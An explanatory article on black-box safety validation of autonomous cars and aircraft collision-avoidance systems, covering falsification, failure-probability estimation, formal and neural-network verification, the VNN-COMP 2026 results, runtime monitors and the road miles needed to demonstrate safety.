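# Black-box safety validation of autonomous systems that operate alongside people

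## What black-box safety validation is

Black-box safety validation tests an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision warning unit, before people's lives depend on it. Engineers run the system's software in a simulation, vary what happens there, and look for conditions under which the system breaks a safety requirement. They work only with the system's inputs and outputs, so they do not need its source code, and having it may help them very little. Engineers call such machines *cyber-physical systems*, meaning software and physical equipment that interact over time. These include ships, robots and planetary rovers as well as cars and aircraft.

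The framework comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), written by five researchers at Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center. The survey gathered methods from several disciplines under one description of the problem. Researchers still build on it. For example, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) adopts its account of safety validation for tests of collision avoidance software on ships.

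### The parts of a validation problem

The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose safety is being tested, such as a car's driving software. Its *environment* is everything it interacts with in the simulation, including people and other vehicles. A *disturbance* is anything in the environment or the sensors that varies and can push the system towards failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to any random quantity that can influence the environment, from wind strength to pedestrian movements, and Stanford AI Lab also lists sensor noise.

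A simulation runs in time steps, each a fraction of a second long. At each step, the system receives sensor readings and responds with an action, then the simulator applies a disturbance, updates the scene and produces the next readings. Testers usually have to consider whole sequences of disturbances, because a misreading that is harmless by itself may cause a collision if the pedestrian then changes pace. If a pedestrian could make any of five movements at each of 20 time steps, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of movements.

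Corso and colleagues write x for such a sequence. They hold the system and the rest of the simulation fixed, so that x alone determines what happens:

s = f(x)

Here s is the series of states the simulated world passes through, and f is the simulator with the system running inside it. A search may try any x, however implausible. The *disturbance model* p(x) is the probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance, or sequence of disturbances, is in the real world. Testers build it from expert knowledge or recorded data.

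The *safety requirement*, written ψ (psi), is a precise statement of what must never happen, and a *failure* is any run that violates it. A single recorded run in which the forbidden event occurs is therefore enough to show a violation. By contrast, no finite run can refute a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination at some unspecified time. Most safety requirements also concern the system and its surroundings jointly, so examining a car alone cannot show that it never hits a pedestrian.

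Testers usually want more than a yes or no from each run. The *safety margin*, called *robustness* in the technical literature, measures how far a run stayed from violating the requirement, and is negative if the run violated it. For cars and aircraft, the margin is often based on the distance of closest approach. When a thousand runs all end without a collision, testers can still see which changes between runs shrink the margin and use them to decide where to search next.

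### Verification, validation and the black box

In systems engineering, *verification* means proving that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means ensuring that it fulfils its purpose in the environment where it will operate. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that many of their algorithms serve both ends, but they prefer "validation" because it emphasizes testing full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions. Sitorus and colleagues observe that the verification literature often treats the search for failures as part of simulation-based verification, so the same activity appears under both names.

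*Formal verification* has a narrower and more stable meaning. It is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its requirement in every case the model covers. Safety validation supports a weaker conclusion. In the survey's terms, a system counts as safe if adequate exploration of the disturbances has found no failure, or if the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. The first criterion depends on what counts as adequate exploration, and Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when the search has found no failure.

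A *white-box method* uses the internals of a system, for example to prove a property of it. A *black-box method* uses only the system's inputs and outputs. In their survey, Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model "is not known or is too complex to explicitly reason about", so a system can be a black box even if its code is public. For current systems, complexity matters more than secrecy. Analysts can prove properties of a small neural network by working through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but such proofs are generally infeasible for a network with millions or billions of weights, even when all of them are known. Whether a system counts as a black box therefore depends on the available analysis tools, and could change as they improve.

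Sitorus and colleagues add that a system may also be treated as a black box because its supplier deliberately conceals how it works. The subsystems of a modern ship may come from different suppliers, each of whom can deliver a simulation model as a compiled program that exchanges values with the others at set moments without revealing its algorithm. A regulator can order a supplier to disclose a secret design, but a very large network would remain intractable to analyze even after disclosure.

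*Gray-box* methods lie in between and use some knowledge of the design. The survey describes one that requires knowing only that a car recognises objects with a trained classifier. Testers run the simulation with an imaginary classifier that gets everything right, then with one that performs badly. They then look for dangerous misclassifications only under the disturbances where the car stays safe with the first classifier but fails with the second.

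A tester using black-box validation doesn't need to know how the system under test works internally, but does need to know what the people around it are likely to do, and how often. Turning this knowledge into a disturbance model, and a general wish for safety into a precise requirement, is a subject in itself.

### Three goals

*Falsification* is the search for any disturbance that makes the system fail:

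find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Here ψ is the set of all runs that satisfy the requirement, and ∉ means "does not belong to". Falsification is good at exposing kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, and it needs no disturbance model. However, its results can be trivial, in which case engineers learn almost nothing about the software from them. Lee and colleagues point out that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line so late that no driving software could avoid the crash.

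*Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failure with the highest likelihood under the disturbance model:

maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

The last-moment swerve now ranks below any failure that requires less unusual behaviour. However, when disturbances vary continuously, p(x) is a probability density, which ranks sequences but does not give the probability of a failure. There may also be several quite different ways to fail, which *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) identifies as a difficulty, along with the rarity of failures. The single most likely failure shows only one of these ways.

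*Failure probability estimation* is the calculation of how probable failure is under the disturbance model:

P(fail) = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ], with x drawn from p(x)

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, and E denotes the average over the disturbance model, so P(fail) is the expected share of runs that fail. The simplest way to estimate it is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs many simulations with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model. If 3 runs out of 1,000 fail, the estimate is 0.3 per cent. Corso and colleagues consider P(fail) important for acceptance and certification because, for many applications, no one can design a system that never fails, so the approving authority needs to know how often it will fail. P(fail) and the most likely failure both depend on the disturbance model p(x), so if that model is wrong, they will be wrong too, however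 well the search works.

### A car and a pedestrian

A very small example is enough to show all three goals at work. A car brakes for a pedestrian who is crossing the road, and two disturbances affect the outcome. The error in the car's estimate of the distance is x₁, with a positive value if the pedestrian is nearer than the estimate. The pedestrian's speed beyond the software's prediction is x₂, with a positive value if the pedestrian moves faster than predicted. Both are independent standard normal variables. Each, in other words, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that about 68 per cent of its values fall between −1 and 1, and knowing one of them gives no information about the other. Written out, the disturbance model is

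p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

This density is highest where both disturbances are zero and falls away equally in every direction. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit the pedestrian, and

safety margin = 6 − x₁ − x₂

The margin is in arbitrary units, and a negative margin means a collision. If the estimate and the prediction are both exactly right, the margin is 6. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, it drops to 4.5, which is still well above zero.

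Falsification looks for any pair (x₁, x₂) that makes the margin negative. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing pair with the highest probability density, and failure probability estimation estimates the share of pairs drawn from the disturbance model that end in a collision. A black-box method has no access to the formula for the margin. It submits two numbers and gets one back. The reader has the formula and can check any answer a method produces, which is seldom possible with a real driving system. In practice, a long sequence replaces the pair and a simulator replaces the formula, but the situation can be similar. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021), for example, tested a rules-based driving policy at a crosswalk with a pedestrian.

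### Automated driving, TCAS and ACAS X

Much of the research concerns cars or aircraft. In automated driving, the system under test may be a complete driving stack, from perception to control, a planner that receives perfect information about its surroundings, or a driver-assistance function. In typical simulations, the system has to keep to a lane, change lanes or cross an intersection, and the failures are mostly collisions and sometimes breaches of traffic law. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of automated-driving tests in industry, reports that practitioners said they already use techniques similar to those researchers propose for estimating rare failures of black-box driving systems, though the large number of variables in a traffic scenario limits what the techniques can do.

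The aviation example is a pair of systems. One is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them when to climb or descend. Its current version has been compulsory on large commercial aircraft worldwide since 2000 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2015). In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), Kuchar and Drumm counted more than 25,000 aircraft with TCAS and put the rate of mid-air collisions among jet transports at one in 100 million flight hours. Better air traffic surveillance is partly responsible for that rate. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), Kuchar described TCAS as extremely successful but rigid, and prone to false alarms when aircraft fly close together.

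The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is the intended successor to TCAS. It estimates the position and speed of nearby aircraft, evaluates each action the pilot could take, and recommends the best one, according to MGHPCC, a research computing centre in Massachusetts. It relies on a probabilistic decision process, whereas TCAS follows hard-coded rules. It has variants for airliners (Xa), helicopters (Xr) and large unmanned aircraft (Xu). Any such system has to cope with noisy sensors and with pilots who respond in different ways, as *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains at the outset. A validation problem treats both as disturbances. The failure testers look for is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

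Lee and colleagues belonged to the ACAS X validation team. They tested prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the failures they found to the developers. Their method, *adaptive stress testing* (AST), searches for likely failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. By early 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, American and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. The article also reports that, after an airliner and a military helicopter collided at low altitude over the Potomac in Washington in January 2025, an FAA manager told investigators that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, as designed, would have given the crew more than a traffic alert, because both suppress commands to climb or descend near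 the ground.

### Origins

The field has roots in control engineering, aviation safety and the statistics of rare events. Control engineers contributed free falsification toolboxes, notably Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), which search for inputs that drive the safety margin below zero. By then, aviation researchers had been simulating encounters between aircraft for decades. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace statistical models of such encounters back to the mid-1980s, built from radar data sets ranging from 1,683 to 427,367 recorded encounters. The statistical methods are older still. In 1951 Kahn and Harris published multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. A related technique, importance sampling, draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common, then reweights the results to recover the true probability.

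Corso, Moss and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the survey, have since written a textbook with Sydney Katz, *Algorithms for Validation*, which MIT Press scheduled for about 10 November 2026. The survey left out formal verification. According to Penguin Random House's description, the textbook covers falsification and failure probability and then formal methods, so it treats search and proof as parts of one subject.

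## Deciding what can be proved

Formal verification covers cases that nobody would have thought to simulate, while a search covers only the runs it tries, so it makes sense to prove as much as possible and leave the rest to simulation. Researchers disagree about how much can be proved. Corso and colleagues consider black-box validation often the only feasible option for large, complex systems, because formal verification must account for every possible execution and therefore scales badly. They are right about complete driving stacks, but their claim was already too strong in 2021 for some parts of a stack and for the rules that determine when a machine must brake or climb. Later work has weakened it further.

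### How the proofs work

A *model checker* explores a system that has finitely many states, so engineers must first divide continuous quantities such as distance and speed into steps. They then list the states and the transitions between them, and write the safety requirement in a formal logic. The program examines every state the system can reach. If one violates the requirement, the program returns the path to it. If none does, the requirement holds throughout the model. Probabilistic model checkers also assign a probability to each transition, and can check that the chance of failure stays under a limit.

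*Theorem proving* avoids the steps by working with symbols. It suits *hybrid systems*, which combine smooth motion with abrupt decisions: an aircraft's path follows a differential equation, while the software advising its pilot switches from one instruction to the next. The usual argument rests on an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start, survives every decision and every stretch of motion, and implies the requirement. Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle. If v is its speed and b the deceleration its brakes can deliver, it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so a suitable invariant is

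gap ≥ v²/2b

A controller that preserves this inequality never hits the obstacle, whatever the speed. People often have to find the invariant themselves. Lee and colleagues point out that a property may still be true even if an attempt to prove it fails.

*Reachability analysis* follows a set of states through time. Suppose the car's speed is between 14 and 15 metres per second and the gap is between 40 and 42 metres. If the speed stays the same, the gap will be between 38.5 and 40.6 metres a tenth of a second later. The program repeats this step by step, and if none of the sets includes a collision, no run that starts in the first set can end in one. To keep the calculation manageable, the program encloses each set in a simpler shape. This shape contains some states that the car cannot reach, and over many steps the surplus can grow until it includes a collision that no real run would produce.

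Neural networks call for a method of their own. Liu, Arnon and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, trace the available techniques to reachability analysis, optimization and search, and the leading tools combine all of these. A typical network computes weighted sums and passes each through a simple function, most often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with two such units:

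y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. *Bounding* takes each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose for the proof. *Branching* then splits the problem at x = 0. The first unit is always 0 on the left half and the second is always 0 on the right, so y is at most 1 on both halves, which proves the property. Real tools use much sharper bounds and process many branches at once on graphics processors. Some are *complete*, meaning that they always find a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the French tool PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks.

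### Four obstacles

The first obstacle to model checking is the number of states. Suppose engineers divide every quantity into 100 steps. An encounter between two aircraft that takes five numbers to describe has 100⁵, or ten billion, states, and a computer can work through them. A road junction with a car and ten other road users, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, takes 44 numbers to describe and has 10⁸⁸ states. Model checkers can handle many states together, which lets them check larger systems, but the number of states still becomes too large as systems grow. Lee and colleagues observe that applications therefore tend to rely on simplified models or examine only part of the system.

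Proof about hybrid systems is also limited in principle, because no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it can reach a given state. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed this in 1995, even for systems whose continuous motion is quite simple. Continuous variables can store the counters of a simple computer, so the general question is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The theorem rules out a universal method but not a proof about one particular aircraft. Reachability tools work around the limit by restricting the time span and accepting an enclosure of the reachable states instead of the exact set.

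ReLU networks are decidable, since each unit is either on or off and the network is linear within any fixed pattern of on and off units. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced their verifier Reluplex, that the problem is NP-complete. They did so by translating a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into networks. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate that clause:

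1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network that adds up these results can output the total number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found a method that is. Because this argument concerns the worst case, it gives little information about the networks that engineers build.

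Faster computers would not help with the remaining obstacle. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is about a person on a road, whereas the driving software receives an array of brightness values. To state the requirement for the network, somebody would have to write down exactly which arrays show a pedestrian, and anyone who could do that would hardly need to train a network for the job. Researchers usually verify *local robustness* instead. They pick one image x that the network classifies correctly, and a small number ε, and try to prove that

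class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i

For a small colour image of 3,072 values, each free to move one step up or down, such a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, images, which is too many to test. Yet a person would see the same picture in all of them, and a photograph taken a moment later would fall outside the proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, deliberately calls what such tools check "properties" rather than "specifications".

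### What the 2026 competition solved

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives the best public measure of neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances on 467 networks, drawn from the 24 sets of instances that at least half the participants voted for. The extended track had another 245 instances in six sets.

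The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances in the regular track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved the whole extended track, where it found more counterexamples (154) than proofs (91). The 94 per cent is slightly flattering. Almost a third of the regular instances concern two sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, and without them the share falls to 91 per cent. The results for six of the other sets show how much depends on the property:

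| Networks and property | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: turn advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller: output stays close to a linear formula | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers: small changes to one image | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object classifiers: tiny camera movements | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
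| Traffic sign classifiers: changes to one image | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier: changes to one image | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks are the most encouraging case. They choose turn advice for an unmanned aircraft from five numbers that describe the encounter, and engineers can state useful requirements directly in those numbers. One property forbids the network from reporting that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. It covers a whole region of encounters rather than only those close to one example. The earliest attempts to verify properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The 47 counterexamples show the networks breaking an expected rule at one instant, but they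 do not show a collision.

The proofs mean less for camera images. The two vision transformers were made shallow and narrow enough to verify, with only two and three layers, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The proofs cover changes of at most one step out of 255 in each colour value. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with the winner's 123. But the designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so this set cannot show whether a tool reports false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers in other sets. Its 200 proofs need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

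For the indoor classifiers, the movements covered by the proofs can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The traffic sign networks are of a type designed for computers with little memory or power, such as a car might carry. The tools proved nothing about these networks, and the winning tool found a misclassification in 36 of the 45 instances. The tools did better on the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, than on the much smaller transformers, and some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can be verified.

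Current driving software can still be far larger than the networks in the competition. Alpamayo 1, a driving model Nvidia released in January 2026, has 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than 100,000 times as many as the transformers. Sasaki and colleagues, reporting on a sister competition in 2026, also note that VNN-COMP concentrates on *open-loop* properties, which concern a network's response to an input. Their own competition considers the *closed loop*, in which each response changes the situation that produces the next input. A network can satisfy an open-loop property at every step and still steer the car gradually off the road.

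A few VNN-COMP problems do include the surroundings. In one set, the network contains the controller, the safety argument and a description of the motion, and the property must hold for every state in a bounded region. The winner settled all 12 instances, six of them with proofs, but the systems had only two to six state variables. For the taxiing controller in the table, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. They joined this network to the controller so that they could state a property over four meaningful inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so testing is needed to find out whether real cameras produce others.

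A verifier's proof may also not hold for the deployed software, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the software rounds at every operation. On 50 instances about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each, so at least one instance received both. The organizers penalized no one, because their rules accept a counterexample that works only within a small numerical tolerance but do not let it overturn a proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that, because of rounding, existing network verification cannot certify that the software is free of faults. It offers 912 test problems that take rounding into account, on networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

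Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which came second in VNN-COMP in 2025, gave 94 answers in 2026 that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. One remedy is to make each tool write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou, and the VNN-COMP organizers would eventually like to require written proofs from all entrants.

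### The proofs about ACAS X

The strongest evidence against the claim that proof is generally infeasible comes from aviation. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses theorem proving to determine in which geometric configurations the advice of ACAS X is safe. Instead of analyzing the software line by line, it uses a hybrid model of the flight to prove where a given instruction, such as "climb", must keep two aircraft apart. Engineers can then compare the system's actual advice with the proved regions.

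A simplified encounter shows what such a theorem looks like. Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and approach each other head-on at a constant closing speed v. The system tells one pilot to climb. The pilot responds after a delay d, and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at a until it is climbing at speed w. It needs 100 feet of vertical separation before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet, or a near mid-air collision occurs. Gaining 100 feet takes 100/w + w/2a seconds once the pilot has responded (provided the aircraft reaches its full climbing speed within those 100 feet), so the advice is safe if the initial distance r satisfies

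r > 500 + v · (d + 100/w + w/2a)

The limit is 8,950 feet for a closing speed of 800 feet per second, a delay of 5 seconds, an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared and a climb of 25 feet per second. Simulation could test this only for as many encounters as time allowed, but the formula holds for all of them because its symbols stand for every permitted value.

It also shows what the proof assumes. If the other aircraft starts to climb at the same moment and the same rate, the vertical separation stays at zero and the theorem no longer applies. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their abstract, which promises safety "under a precise set of assumptions". *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxes the assumption about the other aircraft's motion by treating the encounter as a game in which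 that aircraft makes its own decisions. The paper proves that under certain conditions a safe manoeuvre always exists, which is different from proving that ACAS X will recommend it.

The theorems were still useful in practice. The conference version of the first study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describes cases in which the theorem conflicted with the real system's advice at the time. Engineers can use such conflicts to decide where to look, but a conflict does not establish that the aircraft would collide, because the system may correct its advice a few seconds later. The journal version therefore also covers subsequent advisories. Lee and colleagues, who stress-tested prototypes of the same system in simulation, cite this work as an example of proof on a simplified model. Their simulations complemented the proofs by running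 the actual software.

### Monitors that override an unproved controller

Engineers can also leave the main controller unproved and instead prove the correctness of a *runtime monitor*, a small program that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces it with a simple fallback if it might lead to a violation. Lui Sha described this idea in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer later developed ModelPlex, a method for deriving monitors from proofs about hybrid systems.

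The car approaching an obstacle needs only one rule. Let T be the time between checks and A the strongest acceleration the car can produce. The monitor lets the controller do as it likes if

gap ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b

and otherwise applies the brakes. The first two terms give the distance the car can cover before the next check, and the third gives the distance it would then need to stop. At 15 metres per second, with checks every tenth of a second, an acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared and a braking deceleration of 6, the threshold is 20.8 metres. If the inequality holds, the car will still be able to stop at the next check. If it fails, the car can still stop now, because the previous check ensured it. The invariant survives either way. Since the argument never mentions how the controller works, it applies equally to ten lines of code and to a network with 10 billion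 parameters.

This addresses the problem of size but not the problem of pixels. The monitor needs a measurement of the gap, which in a car usually comes from the same cameras and trained networks that nobody can verify. If the perception software misses the pedestrian, the monitor treats the road as empty and allows the acceleration. The theorem also assumes working brakes and a decent surface. On ice, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared instead of 6, the stopping distance at 15 metres per second rises from 19 metres to 56.

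People are harder to handle than the obstacle in the theorem because they move. A pedestrian a metre from the car's path, moving at 2 metres per second, can be in it within half a second. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car needs 16 metres and 2.3 seconds to stop. A monitor that allowed for every step a pedestrian could physically take would never let a car pass an occupied pavement at that speed. Designers must therefore assume that people will not do certain things. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye stated such assumptions explicitly in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping distance based on how others may reasonably behave. The rules guarantee only that the car will not cause a crash, so it could still be in one caused by someone else.

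### Guaranteed safe AI and proofs written by AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed taking proof much further. The developers of a powerful AI system should, they argued, supply a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Much of this is a far larger version of what the ACAS X researchers did for two aircraft.

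The standard objection to proving safety is that a proof covers only the model of the world it assumes. A few equations describe aircraft motion well, and the main uncertainty is what the pilots do. Nobody has a comparably good model of a city street, and a certificate based on a poor one would give false confidence. The objection is sound, but it also applies to black-box search, which runs in a simulated world and will miss failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out. The two methods differ in how complex a model they can use. Simulation only has to draw the next state from the model, so testers can include detailed sensor models and the actual software, while a verifier has to reason about everything the model contains and usually needs a simpler one. So far, the proposal for guaranteed safe AI offers no counterexample on the scale of a driving stack.

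AI may reduce the labour involved. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to create the verifier vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 regular instances, 56 fewer than the winner. The organizers, who include Bak, recorded no incorrect results for it. That is a remarkable result for a program largely written by an AI model, but it is less convincing as evidence that the program is correct, because in most sets the organizers discover a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The case for checking proofs independently is therefore stronger for tools like this one.

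AI systems can also operate verifiers that people wrote. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes an interface that gives agents such as Claude Code direct access to more than 60 verifiers, sparing engineers much of the specialist work of setting them up. Better tools still leave some gaps in the method. Daggitt (2026) explains that connecting a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it is hard even at the first step, because just writing the network down may crash an interactive theorem prover. More capable AI might well solve that problem. It would have more difficulty with the pedestrian and the camera, because there is no agreed statement of what the proof should establish.

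### Dividing the work

Proof is worth attempting where engineers can state the requirement in quantities that the component receives and are willing to defend their assumptions about its surroundings. Collision avoidance logic, small networks with a few physical inputs (such as those of ACAS Xu), and the rule that determines when a monitor brakes all meet both conditions. Ordinary software faults, such as division by zero, are also good candidates because their definition does not depend on the outside world. Local robustness proofs for camera networks are somewhat useful for comparing networks, but they provide very little support for a claim that a car is safe.

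Testing has to cover perception, the behaviour of other people, the complete system in operation and the assumptions behind the proofs. If a theorem allows the pilot five seconds to respond, somebody must find out how often pilots take longer and what happens when they do. Engineers should therefore list the violation of each assumption as a possible disturbance and give the list to the people who run the simulations. The proof can then reduce the number of runs needed, because testers can skip the cases it covers, provided the deployed software matches the model.

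The earlier example of the car and pedestrian, with a safety margin of 6 − x₁ − x₂, illustrates this division. If neither the distance error x₁ nor the speed error x₂ exceeds 3, the margin cannot fall below 0, so there is no collision. This one-line proof covers infinitely many cases, but it does not cover larger errors. Under the disturbance model, at least one of the two errors exceeds 3 in about 0.27 per cent of crossings. Most of those crossings are also safe, since a large error in one variable usually comes with a modest one in the other. To find out how many end in a collision, testers have to estimate a probability.

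## Why road miles and random simulation are not enough

In the pedestrian example, a collision happens when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 6. The sum of two independent standard normal variables is normal with a standard deviation of √2, so 6 lies 4.24 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of exceeding it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one crossing in 90,000. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot do this calculation, but can run the system many times under realistic conditions, on the road or in simulation, and count the failures. This requires no search algorithm, and the result is easy to explain to a regulator, but it takes a very large number of trials if failures are rare.

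### Trials without a failure

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p must make the test long enough that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

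For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure. More generally, showing that the failure probability per run is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure, or 4.6/p for 99 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, a test that allows one failure needs 4.7/p runs, and one that allows two needs 6.3/p.

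The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that the system is safe. A Bayesian analysis does give such a probability, because it starts from a belief about p and updates it after every run. If it starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, it needs almost exactly the same number of runs. Both calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet, so 3 million runs on the same quiet street would not count.

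In their survey, Corso and colleagues give a different formula for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality. After N runs without a failure, it limits the probability that the failure rate is p or higher to

2 · exp(−2Np²)

Setting this to 0.05 gives N = ln(40)/(2p²), or about 1.84/p². For p of one in a million, that is 1.8 trillion runs instead of 3 million. The inequality is so loose because it covers the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and doesn't use the fact that the failure is rare. At a tenth of a second per run, one computer would finish 3 million runs in three and a half days and 1.8 trillion in about 5,800 years, so a tester who used the survey's formula might give up on a feasible test.

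### The cost of an estimate

The 3/p rule supports a claim that failures are rarer than some limit. To find out how often they actually occur, the tester has to observe some. Monte Carlo simulation estimates p as the number of failures divided by the number of runs N. Each run contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error e:

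e = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN)

and therefore

N ≈ 1/(p e²)

Since pN is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures the tester sees, regardless of how many runs that takes. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, and 1 per cent requires about 10,000.

In the pedestrian example, finding one failure takes about 90,000 runs on average, and estimating the failure probability with a 10 per cent error takes about 9 million. A tester who stopped after 1,000 crossings would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no collision. On one computer, 9 million runs would take 105 days at a second per run, or 17 years at a minute per run. Developers can spread the runs over many machines, but every tenfold reduction in the failure probability multiplies the number of runs needed by ten. Importance sampling can greatly reduce that number.

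### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organization RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to road tests by treating each mile as a trial. American traffic had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the 3/p rule gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. They also worked out the distances for two more ambitious claims and for less severe outcomes:

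| Claim about the cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than this, if the cars are in fact 20 per cent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

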